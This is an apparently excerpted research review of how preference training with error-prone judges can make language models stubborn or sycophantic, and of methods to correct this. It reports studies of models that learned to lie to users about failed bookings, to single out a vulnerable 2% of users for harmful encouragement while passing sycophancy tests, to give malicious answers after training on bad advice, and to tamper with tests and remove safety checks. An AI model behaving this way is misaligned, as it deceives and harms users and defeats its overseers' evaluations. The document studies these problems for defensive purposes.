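The critique doesn't dispute that people approved more wrong answers from these particular models, but it does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF produces the effect. The faulty setup resembles the hardest correction exchanges, in which the model doesn't know the answer and the judge can't check it. Under those conditions, training improved the model's arguments but not its answers. However, nobody objected to the answers in this study, so it doesn't show whether the model would have kept them if challenged.

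### Learning which users to mislead

Carroll had previously helped lead *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a study that trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. OpenAI later added the same kind of signal to the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. In the study, other language models played the users, and the training method learned from ratings of single replies rather than from pairs.

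In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave better ratings when the assistant claimed to have succeeded, so it learned to lie. In another, users described a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged it.

The researchers then reduced the number of users who rewarded encouragement, so that only 2% did. The assistant learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. Sharma and colleagues' tests of sycophancy showed no difference between this assistant and the original model.

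Sensible ratings from 98% of users didn't protect the other 2%, because the assistant could tell the two groups apart, just as the policy in the earlier calculation could recognise popular misconceptions. A model that learns from paid judges usually has no information about the individual judge, so it can't target one of them, but it can still learn which subjects judges tend to get wrong.

In the same study, the harmful behaviours consistently carried over to other scenarios of the same kind, and often to quite different ones. The training included no written reasoning, but when the researchers let the model reason in writing before replying, it justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

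When the researchers asked the model to justify a harmful reply it had given, it reliably argued that the reply was harmless. This is the closest result in this section to a model defending whatever it has said. It is weak evidence of stubbornness, though, because asking for a justification invites a defence, and the researchers give examples rather than a rate. When they confronted the model about treating users differently, it tended to refuse to continue or admit that it had tailored its replies, rather than plainly deny it.

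Removing the worst training examples helped in some scenarios and backfired in others. When GPT-4o-mini filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its success but learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Filtering out obviously stubborn replies might similarly teach a model subtler ways of avoiding a correction, if judges still preferred them.

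No real users took part in the study. Williams and colleagues cite the human experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence that their results are realistic, but the later critique weakens that evidence. The critics accept that training on user ratings has made deployed systems mislead people, but they doubt that Wen and colleagues' experiment shows much about ordinary training on paid judges' labels.

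### From bad advice to malice

The most dramatic examples of spread come from models deliberately trained on wrong answers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

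These OpenAI researchers tried both supervised training and reinforcement learning. They measured malice with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world:

| Training | Source of the errors | What spread |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, GPT-4o | A model wrote bad advice or insecure code on request | Malicious answers on unrelated subjects |
| Reinforcement learning, o3-mini | The grader rewarded inaccurate answers | Malicious answers, more of them in a version without safety training |
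| Reinforcement learning, a model in the o3-mini family | The grader missed cheating on programming tests | No malicious answers, but more deception and removal of safety checks |
| Supervised, GPT-4o | People made mistakes in mathematics and programming | Almost no malicious answers, as long as the model stayed coherent |

Fallible judges are most like the grader that missed cheating, because they can miss a wrong answer when the model defends it well. That grader rewarded programs that appeared to pass their tests, and by the end of training the model tampered with the tests about 80% of the time. The model also became more likely to give confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. A copy trained with a stricter grader almost never cheated. Rewarding cheating that a grader misses can therefore make a model dishonest in other ways without making it malicious. The comparison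 is imperfect, because a model that insists on a wrong answer may sincerely "believe" it, whereas tampering with a test is plainly cheating.

The results for human mistakes are the most reassuring for preference labels. The researchers trained models on people's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and on vulnerable code from real projects. After they excluded models that produced garbled text, less than 1% of the ordinary GPT-4o's answers were malicious, and datasets with mistakes were hardly worse than datasets without them. The researchers don't rule out an effect in other human data, but honest mistakes seem to affect a model's other behaviour much less than bad advice written on purpose.

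Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also measured how much bad data makes a model malicious. In training sets of 6,000 examples, malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure. A pattern of activity in the model linked to morally dubious characters grew stronger when only 5% of the data was bad, which was too little to visibly change the answers to the 44 questions. The researchers could make the original GPT-4o malicious by strengthening this pattern and make the misaligned models less malicious by weakening it.

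This suggests an explanation for the spread. During its initial training on text, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character, including some that would give dangerous medical advice. Training on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate these characters, who behave badly on other subjects too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this account with patterns it extracts from models before any harmful training.

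*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reproduced the effect in four models, which gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Patterns linked to sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to bypass restrictions became more active, while those linked to refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Neither study identifies a character that refuses to admit mistakes.

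In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained open models by imitation on datasets that contained mistakes. Some of these datasets increased all three traits they tracked: sycophancy, malice and a tendency to invent facts. The increase in sycophancy counts against the idea that wrong labels make a model stubborn in general. If errors in preference labels spread in the same way, the model might abandon right answers more often instead of insisting on wrong ones.

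### Why these results don't transfer directly to preference labels

In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce every word of a bad answer, including its tone. In preference training, it learns only from the differences between two replies. Suppose both replies about the Berlin Wall are polite, and the judge wrongly prefers the one that sticks to 1991. The label then favours a false date and a refusal to yield, but it doesn't push the model towards rudeness or malice.

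The 25% of bad health advice is also not comparable to the error rates estimated for HH-RLHF, because the health answers were harmful by design.

OpenAI's experiments with reinforcement learning are closer to RLHF because the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each. The model still became malicious, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on imitating badly written examples. But the grader in that case rewarded inaccurate answers throughout training. Real judges usually reward accurate ones, and their correct labels would discourage the model from adopting a character who gives bad advice everywhere. None of the experiments in the table used preference labels, and none tested a correction exchange.

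### Errors that stay narrow

A faulty reward can also change only the model's phrasing. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning with a checker that makes systematic errors, tied the errors to three-word phrases. With "to the result", the model learned to write that it would "add X to the result" at addition steps, and its answers remained correct. With "reason step by", it began to repeat the question instead of answering it. The model rarely wrote "Let me verify" to begin with, never picked it up, and kept giving correct answers. The study suggests that a faulty reward does lasting harm only if the model produces the rewarded behaviour often enough to learn it and the behaviour interferes with the right answer.

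Language models often keep an answer after an objection, so a model doesn't have to first produce this behaviour by chance. As the worked example showed, when most corrections are false, training can strengthen the behaviour without an obvious loss of accuracy.

Anthropic describes a very narrow effect of wrong labels in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the technical report released with the model. During training, the model sometimes wavered between two answers in its written reasoning, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one example, it repeatedly calculated a triangle's area as 24 square centimetres, then wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident", corrected itself several times and finally answered 48.

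The correct area was 24, but the label for this problem was wrong, so training had given a higher reward to 48. Anthropic often found answer thrashing on problems with wrong labels. Its researchers examined the model's internal activity and traced the answer to a feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. This supports their view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. They didn't see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use and don't expect it often outside training.

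Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, also has a section on answer thrashing. *Answer Thrashing*, an unofficial summary, puts the frequency at about 0.01% of transcripts and says the behaviour was about 70% rarer in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6.

In the triangle example, the wrong label changed the answer to one problem but not the method, since the model kept computing 24. The label came from an answer key rather than from a judge choosing between replies, and no user objected to 48. The example still shows that a model can be unable to settle on an answer it has just worked out. If that happened while a user was correcting the model, it might look stubborn even though its reasoning agreed with the user, but nobody has reported such a case from Opus 4.6.

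### How a general habit of holding could form

In the OpenAI experiments, malicious behaviour spread when much of the data favoured it. A habit of always holding its position can spread more easily in a model, because correct labels favour it too. In the worked example, with 60 false corrections and 40 valid ones, judges preferred holding in 70 of the 100 exchanges. The rule "always hold" therefore fits 70 labels, compared with 78 for the rule "hold if the first answer was right", which fits all but the 22 wrong labels.

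If the judges made no mistakes, the two rules would fit 60 and 100 labels, a gap of 40. The errors narrow the gap to 8, mainly because 16 of the 40 valid corrections now count in favour of holding. If 90 of the 100 corrections were false and the judges erred at the same rates, the rules would fit 85 and 87 labels. The better rule also requires the model to know whether its answer was right, which it may not.

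This calculation makes it plausible that a model would learn a general habit of holding its position, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. The model could instead learn which subjects the judges get wrong, much as Williams and colleagues' assistant learned which users to encourage. Wrong labels on a handful of facts might change only how the model responds about those facts, as seems to have happened with the triangle.

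Researchers could tell these outcomes apart with the experiment suggested earlier, in which the wrong labels all concern one subject. If the model had learned only a few false facts, it would accept valid corrections on other subjects as readily as before. It would reject more of them if it had learned to defend whatever it says, even on questions it had answered correctly before training, where the researchers had replaced its first answer with a wrong one. They would also have to vary how confident and knowledgeable the user sounds, because a model might learn to hold its position only against users who seem unsure.

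## How can training reward firmness only where it is warranted?

In the worked example, the rule "always hold" fitted 70 of the 100 labels, so a model could learn it with little penalty in training. Developers can increase the penalty by adding valid corrections to the training data. Ma and colleagues did this for small models with their combined pairs, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had already proposed training models to balance resisting persuasion with accepting it.

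### Data with both kinds of correction

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended that proposal to longer disputes about knowledge and safety. In its test, DuET-PD, a model answers a multiple-choice question. The user then sends three messages arguing for the right answer if the model was wrong, or for a plausible wrong answer if it was right. Each message names an option as correct and usually adds an appeal, for example to evidence, experts or emotion. After each message, the researchers ask the question again but leave this check out of the conversation history.

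They trained Llama-3.1-8B by DPO on half of the questions and tested it on the rest. GPT-4o-mini wrote the ideal replies, which refuted the user's false corrections and accepted the valid ones. One training set had 24,486 pairs about false corrections, and the other added 22,722 pairs about valid ones. Both also rewarded right first answers. These are the results after three messages:

| Questions and training | Accepts valid corrections | Yields to false corrections | Difference (points) |
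|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, before training | 98.7% | 96.7% | 2 |
| Knowledge, false corrections only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 8 |
| Knowledge, both kinds | 89.4% | 73.5% | 16 |
| Safety, before training | 71.7% | 94.2% | −23 |
| Safety, false corrections only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1 |
| Safety, both kinds | 70.3% | 14.0% | 56 |

Training on false corrections alone made the model almost impossible to correct, and more of the same data made this worse. Training on both false and valid corrections preserved most of its willingness to accept valid ones, but on the knowledge questions the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. The last column shows that it separated the two kinds of correction by only 16 points.

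The contrast between the two subjects probably comes from a difference in the model's knowledge. After training on both kinds, its first answer was right on 89% of the safety questions but only 38% of the knowledge questions. With balanced data, a model gains no advantage from treating every objection alike, but it still needs some way to tell objections apart. It can assess whether the user's option would cause harm on a safety question, but it may have no basis for judging an objection on a knowledge question it can't answer.

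The safety figures for valid corrections are also less certain than they look. They come from only about 50 test questions that the trained models got wrong, although the researchers argued each one in seven ways.

The labels in this experiment came from answer keys. Balanced data offer less protection when the labels come from judges who approve wrong answers, because those labels can still make training favour holding a position over changing it.

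Pandey (*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, 2026) built balanced pairs to stop a model from always disagreeing. Each trivia question appeared once with a user who believed a wrong answer and once with a user who believed the right one. The preferred reply corrected the first user and agreed with the second, so a model that always disagreed would get half of the comparisons wrong. After DPO on these pairs, sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B.

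Pandey doesn't report how often the trained models agreed with users who were right, so the results don't show whether the balancing worked. The users also stated their opinion before the model had answered, so it's unclear how the models would respond to a correction.

Other experiments by Pandey suggest that models often have the information they need to hold firm selectively. A small set of attention heads responded to false statements both when a model judged a claim on its own and when a user pressed the claim. Silencing these heads in Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging claims stayed near 70%. The model apparently detected many of the users' errors and agreed anyway. But 70% is only modestly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so a small model that relied on this signal would still reject many valid corrections.

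### Giving the same answer whatever the user thinks

Consistency training uses no judges. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked a model a plain question and recorded its answer. They then added a remark to the question in which the user preferred a wrong option, and trained the model to give the recorded answer anyway. A second version trains the model's internal activity, instead of its words, to match its activity on the plain question.

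The first version raised the share of questions on which Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer from 67.8% to 79.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 86.0% to 89.2%. Accuracy on plain questions changed by about one percentage point for each model. The second version reduced sycophancy about as much. When the researchers instead used DPO with the plain answer as the preferred reply, Gemini avoided the wrong answer only 73.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues had seen a similar result with Qwen3, which had also shown little sycophancy before training.

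The researchers trained and tested only with users who were wrong. If the training fully succeeds, the model answers as though the user had given no opinion, so a correct opinion can't help it. A model that is right 80% of the time on its own would still be right 80% of the time with any user, including an expert on the subject. Kumaran and colleagues' ideal reasoner would do better by deferring to a user more accurate than itself.

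The method also preserves the model's existing mistakes, because it enforces consistency even on questions that the model answers wrongly by itself, unlike the method of Wei and colleagues. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much of the prompt, but they found only limited signs of this in their tests.

Consistency training, if applied literally to a correction exchange, would teach the model to repeat its first answer after every objection. A developer could instead record what the model concludes after a neutral request such as "Please check your answer", and then train it to reach the same conclusion after "That's wrong". The model would re-examine its answer in both cases, but the user's displeasure wouldn't affect the outcome. The developer would have to exclude messages that contain evidence from this training, since those should affect the outcome.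 Irpan and colleagues didn't test this version.

### When correct labels teach the wrong lesson

Preference training can create a bias towards holding a position even if every label is right and the data contain both kinds of correction. Moya and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that if an irrelevant feature is more common in the better replies, DPO and RLHF give it weight, and collecting more correct labels doesn't remove that weight. As *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) summarises the result for DPO, the weight depends on how far the feature favours the preferred replies on average and how closely it tracks what makes a reply better. The proof assumes that a reply's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training changes the weights only slightly.

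Both replies in a preference pair follow the same user objection, so the objection alone cancels out when training compares them. Training can still attach a weight to whether a reply keeps the disputed answer, because one reply does and the other doesn't.

Suppose 80 of 100 corrections are false, every label is right, and a reply gains $t$ points for being true and $h$ points for holding. The better reply then leads by $t + h$ on false corrections and by $t - h$ on valid ones, so the average penalty is

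$$-0.8\log\sigma(t+h) - 0.2\log\sigma(t-h)$$

If limited training leaves $t$ at 1, this penalty is lowest when $h$ is 0.97. Holding is then worth almost as much as being right, so the better reply to a valid correction scores only 0.03 points higher than the worse one. If 60 of every 100 corrections were false, the penalty would be lowest when $h$ is 0.28, and if 50 were false, when $h$ is zero.

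The damage is greatest when the model can't tell which answer is true, because then only $h$ separates the replies. With $h$ at 0.97 and $k$ at 0.5, a policy that starts with even odds would end up holding 87% of its answers to such questions, even though every label was correct.

Tie training counters this by adding pairs of equally good replies with random labels. For example, the model might say that the Berlin Wall fell in 1990, and the user might reply that it fell in 1988. Keeping 1990 and switching to 1988 are equally wrong, so a coin toss can decide which to label as better. If the model favours holding, a label against holding changes its scores more than a label for holding does, so these pairs push $h$ towards zero. They don't affect $t$, since neither reply is true. In the example with 80 false corrections, adding 50 such ties would lower $h$ from 0.97 to 0.53, and adding 100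 would lower it to 0.37.

Moya and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, that chose between two hotels. In the training data, irrelevant details such as the street number tracked the hotels' quality almost perfectly. The trained model chose the better hotel 92% of the time while this pattern held, but only 64% when the researchers reversed it. After they added 30% ties that differed strongly in the irrelevant details, the figures were 92% and 87%.

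A developer doesn't have to know which irrelevant features the model has learned, because ties reduce the weight of any feature in which the tied replies differ. If the budget covers only some of the available ties, *Selective Tie Learning* proposes choosing those with the most influence on the unwanted feature.

Judges still have to recognise when two replies are equally good. A judge impressed by a calm tone may rate a calm wrong reply as highly as a clumsy right one, and training on that tie would reward correctness less. Allowing ties also can't correct a false belief that the judges share, since the faulty labels remain in the data.

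If most objections are false in real use, as they are in training, a model's tendency to hold its position is useful, and tie labels would remove it. The tendency does harm when the training data exaggerate the share of false corrections, or when the same model also serves experts who are usually right.

### A reward with visible parts

With an ordinary reward model, developers can't see how much of a score comes from truth and how much from tone or agreement. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from separate criteria. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each reply on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The researchers first fitted the weights to rankings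 that the model being trained had produced with guidance from the constitution.

The fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. It was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Because the researchers could see the weight, they could set a penalty on sycophancy by hand. They then used the new reward to choose the best of several replies to each prompt, and trained the models to imitate the chosen replies.

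After training, each model rated the same text once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. In all three models, the gap between the ratings shrank as the penalty grew. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions.

In a second version, Gaebler and colleagues used the rankings to set the size of each weight but not its sign. Desirable behaviours couldn't receive a negative weight, or undesirable ones a positive weight. The researchers report similar results. The same constraint could help against stubbornness if the criteria listed "rejects a valid correction" as undesirable. When judges approve the wrong answer in most valid corrections, an ordinary fit can give that criterion a positive weight, but a constrained fit would set it to zero. The criterion would then neither reward nor penalise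 stubbornness, so the developer would have to add a penalty by hand.

The sycophancy criterion could penalise valid updating if a developer applied it to correction exchanges. The grader compares a reply with fresh replies to the same prompt without the user's opinion, and scores how much the substance changes. A user's liking for a poem is weak evidence of its quality, so a rating that changes in response suggests sycophancy. But a valid correction should change the answer. To avoid scoring that change as sycophancy, the grader must know whether the user is right. In these experiments, the grader was the same model that the researchers were training, so it had the same false beliefs.

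Gaebler and colleagues also planted systematic errors in preference labels, but for job recommendations. The model chose between an occupation held mostly by women and one held mostly by men for people whose names and pronouns indicated their gender. The researchers switched a growing share of the labels to favour the stereotypical choice.

Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotype and also applied it to film recommendations, which the training hadn't covered. Job and film recommendations both changed little under the criteria-based rewards. The criteria included treating people differently by gender, but none specified which gender should get which job, so the reward couldn't directly represent the stereotype.

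This is clear evidence that systematic label errors can affect a model's behaviour on a subject outside the training data. It also suggests that wrong labels would have less influence on a reward without a criterion for firmness. Other criteria, such as clarity or expressed certainty, could still reward firmness indirectly. A misconception shared by the judges could also enter directly through the accuracy scores, and the weights would not protect against it.

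### Room to check the answer

None of these methods can teach a model to check an answer if its replies are too short for checking. Lee's comparison of reply lengths, described earlier for Qwen3-4B, gave a similar result for the larger Qwen3-8B. Raising the reply limit from 96 to 1,024 tokens increased the share of wrong answers it corrected from 22% to 43%, while the share of right answers it dropped stayed at about 13%. On a set of science questions, longer replies increased the share of wrong answers Qwen3-4B corrected from 21% to 50%, and it dropped 3.6% of its right answers at either length, so short replies had mostly hidden its ability to correct itself.

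When Lee made OLMo 2 7B give its final answer immediately, it never changed an answer. When it could reason in a full reply, it dropped 20% of its right answers and corrected 34% of its wrong ones. A developer who rewarded or tested only immediate answers might wrongly conclude that this model had no sycophancy to remove.

The token limit also needs to be high enough for the model to finish its reply. Even with a limit of 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 39% of right answers when its reply was cut off, compared with 12% when it finished. Harder questions may cause both long replies and mistakes, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Still, a reward based on an unfinished reply may depend more on where the text stopped than on what the model would have concluded. Full replies may also improve training, but this is an inference from Lee's tests.

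Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B firm only when it was right. Lee used a statistical test on the model's internal activity to estimate whether its first answer was correct and, only when the answer passed, used steering to strengthen the model's tendency to keep it. Given one right and one wrong answer, the test picked the right one about 81% of the time. But selective steering improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points, compared with the 6.9 points it would have gained with perfect knowledge of which answers were right. The model could not reason before responding in this experiment, but the difference shows how much selective firmness depends on recognising the model's mistakes.

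### A test with four outcomes

Developers can check whether training has worked by disputing a model's answers to questions with known answers, and counting four outcomes separately. Suppose three versions of a model each start with 800 right answers out of 1,000, and a user disputes all of them. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| Outcome | Before training | Stubborn version | Discerning version |
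|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer kept | 560 | 760 | 760 |
| Right answer dropped | 240 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong answer corrected | 120 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong answer not corrected | 80 | 190 | 100 |

A common sycophancy score measures the share of right answers that a model drops when challenged. Training has cut it from 30% to 5% in both new versions, so the score can't distinguish them, even though one version corrects 50% of its mistakes and the other corrects 5%. A score that counts every changed answer as sycophantic would be worse because it would favor the stubborn version, giving it 5% and the discerning version 14%.

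Final accuracy separates these two versions, at 86% and 77%, but it can still mislead because real users don't dispute every answer. When users do dispute every answer, the original model ends at 68%, so the stubborn version's 77% looks like a clear improvement. If they instead dispute 10% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, as in the worked example, and each model keeps or changes disputed answers at the same rates as before, the original model ends at 84.8% and the stubborn version at 80.2%. The ranking reverses because most of the objections are now valid. A developer can use the four outcomes to recalculate accuracy for any group of users.

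Tan and colleagues' results show this problem. Of the nine models they tested on safety questions, GPT-4o yielded least often to false corrections (12.5%) but also accepted the smallest share of valid ones (26.3%). Ranking the models by the first figure alone would have put the one that was hardest to correct when wrong at the top. The second figure is based on only the 70 or so questions GPT-4o got wrong, and some of its refusals to change may reflect disputable answer keys.

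An accurate model gives few wrong answers on which to test whether it corrects itself. With 50 wrong answers, a measured correction rate of 50% could be off by about 14 points in either direction, and with 200 by about 7. Asking harder questions to get more wrong answers is better than inserting wrong answers into the conversation, because a model may treat an inserted answer differently from one it gave itself, as Gemma did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

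Judges should also give more weight to a reply's final answer than to its opening words. In Lee's tests, OLMo 2 opened about 80% of its replies by conceding to the user, but it abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers. A judge who relied on those openings would have greatly overstated how often the model gave in.

Developers should test objections with and without evidence separately, because a test that uses only one kind can't show how evidence changes a model's responses. Tan and colleagues compared messages that only named another answer with messages that added evidence. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, evidence raised the average acceptance of valid corrections from 78% to 86%, but it also raised yielding to false ones from 32% to 41%. The added evidence made these two models more likely to change their answers, but no better at telling good arguments from bad. In the seven open models,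 evidence slightly reduced both rates.

The labels also need checking by people who know the right answers and haven't seen the judges' verdicts. Irpan and colleagues checked the model judges they used for harmful requests in this way. They labelled 80 replies themselves for one judge and agreed with 91% of its verdicts, then labelled 104 for another and agreed with 79%. They deliberately picked replies that were likely to be hard to judge, which helps to find mistakes but probably overstates the average error rate.

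A developer should measure label errors separately for false and valid corrections. In the worked example, the error rate on valid corrections was much higher than the average. Each risky subject also needs its own sample. If judges are wrong on 60% of the valid corrections of popular misconceptions, it takes about 100 labels from that group to be reasonably sure that the error rate is above half. A random sample of 100 from the whole dataset might contain only a few of them. If the sample shows that most of a subject's labels on valid corrections are wrong, the developer should keep that subject's labels out of training until someone who knows the answers has relabelled the exchanges.
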